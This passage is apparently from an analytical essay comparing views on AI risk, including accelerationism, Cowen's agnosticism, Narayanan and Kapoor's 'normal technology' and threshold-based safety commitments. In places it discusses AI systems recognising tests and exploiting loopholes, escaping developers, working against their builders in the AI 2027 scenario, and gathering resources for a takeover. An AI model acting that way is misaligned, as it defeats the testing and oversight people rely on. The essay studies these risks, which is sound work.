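With growth this fast, even large errors in estimating the brain's complexity have little effect on the predicted arrival date. Kurzweil calculated that if brain cells were a thousand times more complex than he had assumed, computers would match the brain only about nine years later. If he were wrong by a factor of a billion, the delay would be about 24 years. This is a good reason for confidence about hardware, as long as the trend continues, but much less so about software, because nobody knows how many doublings of speed would make up for a missing idea.

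Kurzweil thought commerce was driving the trend. At his speech-recognition company, each slightly more intelligent version sold better than the one before, and the company couldn't give away a version two generations old. He said tens of thousands of projects were advancing machine intelligence in similarly small steps, and that "we would have to repeal capitalism" to stop them. He still accepted what he called "fine grained" relinquishment, such as engineers agreeing never to build tiny machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. But he thought that abandoning a whole field would push the work into secrecy and leave the expertise to the least responsible people.

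### Mechanize and the technology tree

However accurate Kurzweil's dated predictions have been, a smooth trend doesn't show that nobody could have interrupted it. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) look for evidence in the history of invention that people can't change the course of technology. They expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where the water will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

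They reason that inventions depend on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon takes the next step, and often several people do at once. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, working on different continents, independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies with no contact also converged. The Aztecs whom Hernán Cortés met in 1519 had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies, much as the Spanish did. Barnett and his co-founders estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

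These cases show that individual inventors matter less than people tend to think. If Bell had given up, Gray would have invented the telephone. The cases don't show what would have happened if governments had banned everyone from building telephones, because no government tried. A list of successful inventions also leaves out anything people could have built but didn't.

Barnett and colleagues discuss two apparent exceptions, nuclear power and human cloning. The United States nearly ended nuclear power, but they say this was easy because coal, oil and gas could do the same job for nearly the same price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Human cloning, they argue, would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so a single generation of restraint is little evidence that it can be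 prevented. When the US government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, its efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread online. They conclude that nobody can prevent a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages.

That rule is plausible, but whether it covers superintelligence depends on what superintelligence would do, since a machine that kills its owners gives them no advantage. If the leaders of every major power shared Yudkowsky's view, most of their incentive to build superintelligence would disappear. Vinge thought fear would not be enough to stop development, and he may be right if each power suspects that another will take the risk. So the argument for inevitability must also assume either that AI will look safe enough to the people building it or that they will be unable to trust one another to hold back.

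### Physics and markets

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, bases its case on physics and markets. Its best-known advocate is Guillaume Verdon, founder of the company Extropic, who writes online as Beff Jezos. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) begin with the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter rearranges itself to capture energy from its surroundings. They infer that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy. They treat life, intelligence and capitalism as successive products of this tendency, and say that e/acc follows the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations. Their lack of any particular loyalty to biological life is a difference in values rather than in forecasts.

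Even if the physics is right, it gives little guidance about AI. Thermodynamics describes which way a process tends to go, not how fast it goes. Diamond is less stable than graphite at room temperature, yet it turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice. A tendency to capture more energy also does not favour the outcomes that people want. And if the universe did tend towards some future, that would not give people a duty to help bring it about.

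*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also makes a better argument, about control. Governments see only part of a changing economy, through reports that lose accuracy on their way up the hierarchy. Officials then plan with models simple enough for people to understand. Verdon and his co-author conclude that accurate control of such a system is "practically impossible", and that society does better when many people try different things.

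They support this with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. To see how this might work in business, suppose half of an industry's output comes from firms growing at 2% a year and half from firms growing at 10%, for an average of 6%. A year later the faster firms produce a larger share of the output, so the average growth rate has risen to about 6.15%, although no firm is growing any faster. If every firm had grown at 6%, the average would have stayed at 6%.

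Selection like this works only when the rest of the population survives a failure. Suppose 100 laboratories try different designs, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing badly. If a failure ruins only the laboratory responsible, the industry loses one laboratory on average and learns from it. If a single failure kills everyone, the chance of disaster is about 63%, and trying more designs raises it. e/acc offers no reason to think that an AI failure would harm only the laboratory responsible.

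In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) makes a similar argument without the physics. He calls the market economy a "discovery machine" and borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that useful knowledge is scattered among buyers and sellers, where no central planner can collect it. Sellers who make something nobody wants, he argues, either change or go out of business.

This feedback is weak when the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Andreessen cites William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, and takes this as evidence of how much innovators give to society. But a developer who keeps a small share of the benefits may also bear a small share of the damage, and will then take risks that the rest of society would refuse.

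### Two kinds of confidence

Accelerationists hold different beliefs about predictability. Kurzweil and the founders of Mechanize claim to know the endpoint. Andreessen trusts a process whose results nobody can plan, and he denies being a utopian. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* similarly describes e/acc supporters as people who want to go forward into the unknown because they think we learn only by doing. Verdon combines the two outlooks. He thinks the economy is too chaotic for anyone to control but is confident about its long-run direction, which is consistent because one can claim to know the endpoint without claiming to know the path.

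Accelerationists also disagree about what AI will do to society. Andreessen believes that technology increases the need for human work and that free markets guarantee high employment however good machines become. Barnett and colleagues expect machines to take over virtually all human jobs, and think people should be glad of it. So people with different forecasts, and different beliefs about how predictable the future is, favour the same policy, which counts against the reduction claim. Accelerationists do all expect the result to be good, which the bare claim leaves out.

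### Three claims in one

Accelerationists often conflate three claims: that advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone does, that its effects will be good, and that speeding it up matters. Some of the writers discussed here do not accept all three.

| | Will it arrive whatever anyone does? | Will its effects be good? | Should people speed it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Yes, if it is possible at all | Unclear, and extinction is possible | Does not call for this |
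| Kurzweil | Yes | Mostly, with grave dangers | Opposes giving up whole fields |
| *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* | Physics favours it | Yes, for intelligence in general | Yes |
| Andreessen | No, the future is open | Yes | Yes |
| Barnett and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Unlike Vinge, who accepted inevitability without expecting a good outcome, Andreessen expects a good outcome but doesn't think anything guarantees it. He defines accelerationism as the deliberate propulsion of technology "to ensure" that progress continues to accelerate, which would be unnecessary if progress followed an unbreakable law. He also ends his manifesto by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who says the future is "open, not predetermined".

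Andreessen's account of nuclear power shows how far he is from Mechanize. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by the year 2000, and the country didn't build them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the idea that a technology should be held back until it is known to be safe, and calls the loss of nuclear power perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime. His anger at safety advocates makes sense only if they can change the course of a technology, and if he is right about nuclear power, a movement of worried people did so for decades.

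### If AI is coming anyway, why hurry?

The claim that nobody can change the course of AI is hard to reconcile with the demand to speed it up. Urging people to go faster makes sense only if they can affect the pace of development, and if they can do that, they can presumably affect other aspects of it too.

The best reply is that people can change the timing of discoveries but not their order. Barnett and colleagues accept that barriers can cause delay, and think delay would be harmful because AI could bring cures that extend billions of lives. Andreessen goes further and calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been delayed, "a form of murder". This reply is consistent and gives a real reason to hurry.

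The case for hastening advanced AI depends on how the lives lost to delay compare with the lives saved if delay reduces the risk of extinction. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, so that a year's delay would lead to 10 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. If AI would prevent 60 million deaths a year, roughly the number worldwide, the threshold would be 0.75 points. Counting future generations would lower both thresholds.

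An accelerationist can answer that a year's delay wouldn't lower the risk even that much, or would raise it by letting a less careful developer take the lead. The reduction claim fits this disagreement quite well. Two people who want to save as many lives as possible, and who agree about what AI could cure, may disagree about whether to hurry only because they disagree about how much a year of preparation would achieve.

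Some people who want AI quickly might prefer a slower pace for now. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, uses the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". If rushing carried a 20% chance of an accident that led to a ten-year ban, the expected delay would be two years, so a one-year pause that prevented the accident would be the faster choice.

Granting that people can change the timing also undermines the claim that the order is fixed. The technology tree fixes the order only where one invention depends on another. Lenses had to come before telescopes, but no such dependency determines whether AI that can design a dangerous virus arrives before or after a cheap way to detect one. If the AI is due in 2030 and the detector in 2033, delaying the AI by four years or bringing the detector forward by four years would reverse their order. In *Technocalvinism*,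 a reply to Mechanize, Drago (2025) likewise rejects total technological determinism and argues that people can choose to develop some technologies before others.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had already proposed a programme of this kind in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He agrees with Andreessen that delaying technology does great harm, but thinks AI is fundamentally different from other technologies and deserves unique care. He calls his position d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. As the Center for AI Safety explained in its newsletter, he would rather build technologies that protect people from catastrophe than give governments control of AI to provide that protection. Simple examples of defensive technologies are filters that remove viruses from indoor air and software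 that is much harder to hack.

Buterin therefore accepts steering, but mostly by choosing what to speed up. This approach needs no treaty, and private investors can begin without anyone's permission. When the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed him, it also promoted a start-up programme for defensive technologies. The programme paid founders' living costs for twelve weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in their companies.

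The approach also requires less foresight than most regulation. Air filters would be useful whether the next dangerous virus came from an AI system, a laboratory accident or a bat, so money spent on them wouldn't be wasted if forecasts about AI were wrong. Even someone who thinks advanced AI is inevitable could support the approach, because it would leave the world better prepared when AI arrives.

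In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), Verdon and Buterin debated whether anyone can or should steer AI's progress. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* says Buterin's side wants to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. Both men call themselves accelerationists, so the label alone doesn't show what someone believes about steerability.

One difficulty for Buterin is that many technologies serve both attack and defence. A program that finds security flaws helps whoever uses it first, whether to repair the flaws or exploit them. Another is timing, since his historical examples include smog, acid rain and ozone depletion, which people dealt with after years of visible harm. Yudkowsky would reply that a superintelligence would not give people years to respond, and could find ways around defences designed by less intelligent people. Defensive technologies would probably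 help most against people who misuse AI and against AI systems weaker than the ones Yudkowsky fears.

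## The view that nobody can foresee the outcome and society should adapt as it learns

People who doubt that anyone can foresee AI's effects tend to favor measures such as Buterin's air filters and to distrust laws aimed at one predicted catastrophe. They include Tyler Cowen, Dean Ball and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. All four expect society to adapt as it learns what AI does, but they differ on how much anyone can steer AI in the meantime. Cowen thinks nobody can stop AI from arriving, while Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stay in control of it throughout.

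### Cowen's radical agnosticism

Cowen argues in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) that nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea what they would bring. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Cowen would still choose to have printing. He says people can imperfectly foresee the short-term effects of such a technology, but nobody is good at foreseeing its medium- or long-term effects. He therefore responds to forecasts of extinction with "radical agnosticism", under which he considers every specific scenario pretty unlikely.

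He also thinks people argue themselves into pessimism. It is easy to describe how everything might end and hard to describe how a good future would work, so the longer people discuss an unknown future, the gloomier they become. This is a fair warning about vivid stories, but disaster may be easier to describe partly because it is more likely, just as a machine has far more ways to break than to work.

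Cowen imagines someone asking whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He replies that staying on the ground isn't an option. Americans have lived through an unusual period of physical safety without radical technological change, and he thinks that period is ending whatever they do about AI. If they wait, China may take the lead, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation when governments can't revive the World Trade Organization. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", though he supports work on alignment and has funded some of it. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) introduces an interview in which he argues that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of a risk that is far from certain.

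Cowen makes several medium-term forecasts himself. He predicts that the calm will end soon, that AI's benefits will considerably outweigh its harms and that governments won't cooperate. If nobody can forecast the medium term, it's unclear why anyone should trust these predictions. His history also couldn't include an invention that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to write about it. The record of past inventions would therefore look reassuring even if such inventions were possible.

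### Does ignorance make the risk low?

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that something will be fine because we have no idea how it will go. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would be comforted by not knowing what was going to happen.

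Perhaps Cowen means that inventions hardly ever kill everyone, so our estimate of the risk should start very low. Alexander answers that the estimate depends on which past cases you count. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, which suggests a risk near 0%. But a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier human-like one about a dozen times, and the older species died out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. Choosing one comparison over the other requires an argument, which Cowen hasn't given.

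Or perhaps he means that extinction is only one of many possible futures. That doesn't make it unlikely, because nothing makes those futures equally likely. If you treated them as equally likely, you could list a hundred possibilities for the starship, from alien missionaries to an empty hull, and conclude that the chance of death is 1%. You could then halve that chance by listing another hundred.

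At the time, Alexander estimated a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction. He says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone who gives a different figure needs a specific argument. This rule has the same flaw as the list of a hundred futures. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change little" can't each have a probability of 50%, since at most one can be true.

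So Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make the risk low, but it doesn't make it 33% either. Cowen's better argument is the one about the plane, because it doesn't depend on the odds of disaster. He argues that if advanced AI is coming whatever Americans do, they may as well benefit from it. Most of his policy rests on this claim about steerability, but the claim leaves more room for action than he concludes. People who couldn't turn the starship around would still want to prepare for its arrival, and because people are building AI themselves, they may also be able to influence what arrives.

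### Ball's case against early rules

Ball objects to writing rules before anyone knows what they should cover. Legislators have to decide which systems a law applies to, who is responsible for them and what those people must do, and each choice relies on a prediction. If the prediction turns out to be wrong, the law usually stays in place because companies have already organised themselves around it and some benefit from it.

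In August 2024, for example, California's legislature passed an AI safety bill that covered models based mainly on the computing power and cost of training them. Two weeks later, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its improvement to computing for longer while answering. The governor vetoed the bill, but if it had become law, its measure of danger would have been going out of date from the start. In a similar example from Narayanan and Kapoor, a law might label all of insurance "high-risk", though the work ranges from deciding claims to reading text off scanned forms.

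Waiting can be hard to undo as well. Once a company has published a model that anyone can download, legislators cannot recall it. They can, however, make a rule easier to change by giving it an expiry date or letting an agency update its thresholds. Ball's argument is therefore strongest against detailed, permanent rules. It is weakest against rules that produce information, such as disclosure requirements, which he favours.

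Ball's worry also depends on law having a strong and lasting effect on AI, because a bad rule would do little damage if nobody could change the course of the technology. He thinks governments can steer AI, though he expects them to do it badly if they start too soon. He is therefore much further from technological determinism than Cowen.

### How Narayanan and Kapoor get from slow diffusion to human control

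Narayanan and Kapoor set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over several decades. They explicitly reject determinism, and they begin their argument that people will stay in control with how slowly organisations adopt new tools.

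A laboratory can invent a method quickly, but somebody must then turn it into products, and organisations must learn to use them. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign whole factories to benefit from it. Early use of AI was also limited. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

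Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Small errors also add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about two-thirds of the time.

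Organisations try a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

Because people hand over authority gradually, they have many chances to withhold it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that capability will probably keep growing and want to limit power instead, with methods engineers already know. Without having a person approve every action, a company can monitor a system, make it stop automatically when something goes wrong and give it access only to what its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to do this mostly out of self-interest,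 since badly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes, and want regulation to fill the gaps. More and more human work would then consist of supervising AI.

The argument also assumes that AI will not become capable enough to take power that people withhold from it. Narayanan and Kapoor defend this assumption by arguing that people will have AI tools too, and that in many important tasks chance limits how well anyone can do, and skilled people are already close to that limit. The title of Narayanan's interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), expresses this idea.

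The reliance on early trials is one weakness of this view, because Yudkowsky's point about the ten-dollar loan applies to all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem" and expect better AI to help detect it.

A more serious difficulty is that AI companies don't wait decades to use their own products. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a conference of AI researchers that their own field was the first that had to adapt. The OpenAI agents' hack of Hugging Face didn't depend on hospitals or banks adopting them.

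Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), that attackers can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. An AI system that had escaped its developers could do the same. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to expect people to control the systems they knowingly use, but a poor reason to expect them to control systems acting without permission. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on society's defences to deal with such systems. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

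### Does intelligence help with long-range plans?

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman gave a more detailed reason to think AI couldn't simply outmanoeuvre people, which is that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans. Complex weather models easily beat simple rules of thumb when forecasting a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks the further ahead they forecast, until even the best model does little better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman think companies and countries are just as hard to predict, so an AI might far outdo a human engineer but would have a much smaller advantage, if any, over a human chief executive.

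Barak and Edelman say a takeover would therefore set an AI with its own long-term goals against people using AI systems that each do short, checkable jobs. If intelligence adds little to long-range planning, the people would not necessarily lose. As evidence that it adds little, they cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which men in law, medicine and engineering scored higher than chief executives and politicians. That evidence is weak, because the difference in intelligence between any two of those men is tiny compared with the difference people worry about between humans and a future AI.

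They also argued that developers would find it hard to train AI on long tasks with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.6% of 100-step attempts will reach a reward. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to produce agents that carry out long software jobs, so this part of the argument now looks much weaker.

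The main objection is that taking power may not require a long-range plan. A sailor can't predict the gusts an hour from now but still reaches the harbour by correcting course. An AI could likewise gather money, computers and access, which are useful for almost any goal, and respond to events faster than people can. It could do much of this through hacking and engineering, short-term skills at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel.

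Barak and Edelman answer that defenders would get the same skills from their own AI systems. That helps only if those systems are reliable and people still contribute something. Chess is a discouraging precedent, since teams of humans and engines used to beat engines alone, until the engines became so strong that the human partner no longer helped. Barak and Edelman are probably right that nobody can plan a decade of politics like a chess game, but this limits an AI's foresight more than its power.

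### "Normal" is also a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their phrase is a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction is fairly bold. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades and adoption to stay slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They also expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

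They are much less confident about what follows. They say that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict computers. Their position is nearly the reverse of Yudkowsky's, since they forecast the path for a few decades but decline to predict the eventual outcome.

Economic figures from 2026 are only a weak test of this. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), asked whether AI is normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, he agreed with them about jobs, because American growth was average, unemployment was below 5% and employment was rising even in some occupations that had seemed vulnerable. But people who expect a sudden transformation also expect the years before it to look fairly ordinary. Suppose such figures had a 70% chance of appearing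 if those people are right and a 95% chance if AI is a normal technology. Someone who began with 50% confidence in the normal-technology view should then move only to 58%. *AI is not normal technology* also argues that gradual effects at first don't show that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies.

New models don't settle whether this view is right. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood the view. By the same reasoning, an impressive model doesn't refute it, since their thesis is about what happens after a model exists. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they grant that their worldview can seem almost tautological.

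Other results would be stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They would be wrong about something central if AI clearly beat teams of trained forecasters at predicting elections, or if hospitals and courts handed major decisions to AI within a year or two of a new model's release. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* reports that Narayanan would also significantly change his mind if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That test would need to specify how many kinds of errand the assistant must handle and how often it may fail.

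The most important test of this view is AI that does AI research. The 2025 essay said the argument for slow effects would hold even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast. In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement. That claim is narrower because it excludes the event that many of his opponents expect. He added that he isn't very worried about it, because no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

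Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published the latest statement of this view on 10 November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organisation that will study how AI's capabilities turn into effects on society. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They report rapid progress on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended research. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents produced in the first trials, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat as models improve. If the agents passed, that would remove one of the researchers' main reasons for doubting that self-improvement is near, though the researchers would still expect people and organisations to slow its effects.

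The same announcement offers an alternative to the reduction claim. Kapoor and colleagues sort people by whether they take AI's transformative potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. This puts many AI chief executives in the same group as some of their fiercest critics, because both expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Belief in obstacles is relevant to both predictability and steerability, since obstacles slow events down and give people time to act. But someone could accept that AI's effects are unpredictable and still disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about how strong the obstacles are, and a general question about predictability would miss that disagreement.

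### Can vague odds justify costly rules?

Alexander's reply doesn't settle what a government should do if it accepts that the risk may be high. Narayanan and Kapoor think probabilities of extinction can't guide that decision. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier journeys, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. For AI catastrophe there are no comparable past cases and no precise model, so the figures are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists a 2024 essay on the subject that describes speculation as "laundered through pseudo-quantification".

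Vague odds are a good reason to hesitate over restrictions that would do great harm, but a poor reason to reject those that would do little. Suppose a measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the risk is 0.12%, the figure the sceptical forecasters gave for existential catastrophe, the measure saves about 960,000 lives in expectation out of 8 billion. If it is 20%, the worried group's figure, the measure saves 160 million. If the measure also caused 10 million deaths by delaying cures, it would be worthwhile on the higher estimate and harmful on the lower one. If it caused 100,000 deaths, it would be worthwhile on both.

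The calculation assumes that the measure reduces the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this about the restrictions they oppose most, which would limit who can have powerful AI. If a few companies supplied every model, a flaw in one model would expose everyone who relied on it, and fewer researchers would have the access to study safety. This is the problem of the two levers again, and a better estimate of the risk doesn't solve it.

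They also object, for reasons unrelated to forecasting, that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone could share all of Bengio's beliefs about AI and still oppose licensing for this reason, which counts against the reduction claim. A worried person can answer that building the technology also imposes danger on people who reasonably reject it.

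Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Governments could protect whistleblowers, require reports of accidents, screen orders for synthetic DNA and help hospitals find flaws in their software. They could also keep regulating particular uses of AI. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, notes that the argument against early safety laws doesn't apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

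Most of these measures, like Buterin's air filters, don't depend on a forecast. But Narayanan and Kapoor also favour wider access to powerful AI, including models that anyone can download, and admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They say that policies should do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Promoting open models fails that test by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, and the case for it depends on the forecast that AI will remain a normal technology.

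In their reply to Thompson, they argue that restricting access would gain little time anyway. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the methods for building AI are widely known and rivals can match the leading models within months. They accept that a short delay may help defenders prepare, and a few months could be valuable to someone repairing a power grid's software.

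Kapoor and Narayanan's plan would require legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and small firms to improve their defences. They acknowledge that the American government is bad at this kind of work, and that by May 2026 it had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency rules and independent audits. If that doesn't change, they expect governments to resort to the restrictions they oppose, which they think would be more burdensome and less effective than their plan.

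## The view that an uncertain future can be steered by deliberate choices

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to an uncertain future by building up society's defences. Others who are about as uncertain think deliberate choices can also change how AI develops. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, along with much of the AI safety field, want companies and governments to be ready to slow or stop dangerous systems. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, and some critical scholars of technology, want political control over what companies build AI to do.

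### The evidence dilemma

A government that acts on thin evidence may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. People who accept that the dilemma exists can still disagree about policy. Kapoor helped write the report, and Narayanan, Hinton and Acemoglu were senior advisers, though the four want quite different things from governments.

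Bengio and colleagues think that even up to 2030, AI progress could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. Waiting for better evidence may not help much. They report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous capability. Waiting improved the clue in the earlier example of the two levers, but here it would make the clue worse if models learn to recognise tests faster than researchers improve them.

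The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes some measures that require safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, and others that require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. The choice between them matters most when there is little evidence either way, because a company could then release its model under the first kind of measure but not the second.

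### Why the option to stop is valuable

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing, or obliged, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. If he is right, a single probability of catastrophe is hard to interpret. For example, Hinton told the BBC in December 2024 that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. That figure combines how dangerous Hinton thinks AI is with how well he expects people to respond, so someone could accept the figure and disagree with him about both.

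Some invented numbers show why people who are unsure about AI might care so much about being able to stop. Suppose a powerful system has an 80% chance of being safe, which would be worth 100 in some unit, and a 20% chance of being catastrophic, which would cost 1,000. Building it regardless is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120

so it would be better not to build it. Now suppose that if the system is dangerous, its developers have a 70% chance of noticing in time and stopping without loss. The value becomes

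0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 20

and going ahead carefully beats refusing. The break-even point is a 60% chance of noticing in time. Yudkowsky would put that chance near zero for a superintelligence, which is why he wants nobody to build one. Amodei evidently puts it higher. They could agree on everything else in the example and still reach opposite conclusions, which fits the reduction claim well.

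### *AI 2027* as a method

Scenarios can help people identify when they would need to stop. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four colleagues in April 2025. In it, a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to automate AI research. In autumn 2027 its researchers find evidence that their newest system is working against them, while a Chinese rival is only months behind. In one of the story's two endings, OpenBrain continues and its AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, it slows down and rebuilds its systems so that people can read their reasoning. Humanity survives, though a small committee ends up with enormous power.

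The authors wrote the story one period at a time, each time asking what would probably happen next, and threw out whole drafts. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises in which people played governments, companies and AI systems.

A story this detailed is unlikely to come true. If it had ten important turns and each had an 80% chance of following from the one before, all ten would happen only about 11% of the time. But the choice at the fork would be much the same in 2035 as in 2027. It would still be hard because a rival is close behind and the evidence of danger falls short of proof. Planners can prepare for that choice without knowing its date, which the authors have since revised more than once.

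A vivid story can still mislead people, as Cowen warned. This one relies on the forecast that AI will soon automate AI research. If it doesn't, or if progress comes from many companies at once, the fork the story describes may never appear in a similar form. So planners probably need several scenarios, written by people who disagree with one another.

### Thresholds

Companies can also decide in advance what they will do if a model is dangerous. In an "if-then" commitment, a company names a capability that would create an intolerable risk without better safeguards and tests its models for it. If a model has the capability, the company adds the safeguards or holds the model back. As Open Philanthropy pointed out, people with a range of beliefs about AI progress can accept this approach, because the promised actions depend on a model having the capability. For example, someone who thinks AI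 will never help anyone make a weapon loses little by promising to act if it does. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how a company might test whether its model provides help with biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps in an attack, some with the model and some without it, and researchers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Adding safeguards without proof of danger is one practical answer to the evidence dilemma.

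Thresholds reduce the need for foresight but don't remove it. Suppose safeguards take eight months to build and the capability they guard against doubles every four months. It will grow fourfold while the engineers work, so they have to start by the time it reaches a quarter of the dangerous level. If progress speeds up to a doubling every two months, the capability will grow sixteenfold in the same time, and engineers who started at a quarter of the dangerous level will finish when the model is at four times that level.

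In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives much the same reason for slowing down. He thinks AI has been advancing extremely fast since about the summer of 2026, and wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

Commitments of this kind also depend on accurate tests. In a November 2026 METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Developers therefore also need to monitor models in use, where they may catch problems the tests missed. Monitoring finds a problem only after it has begun, so it helps most with harms that start small.

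### Limits measured by perplexity

Companies have so many capabilities to test for that a single number would be very convenient. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards.

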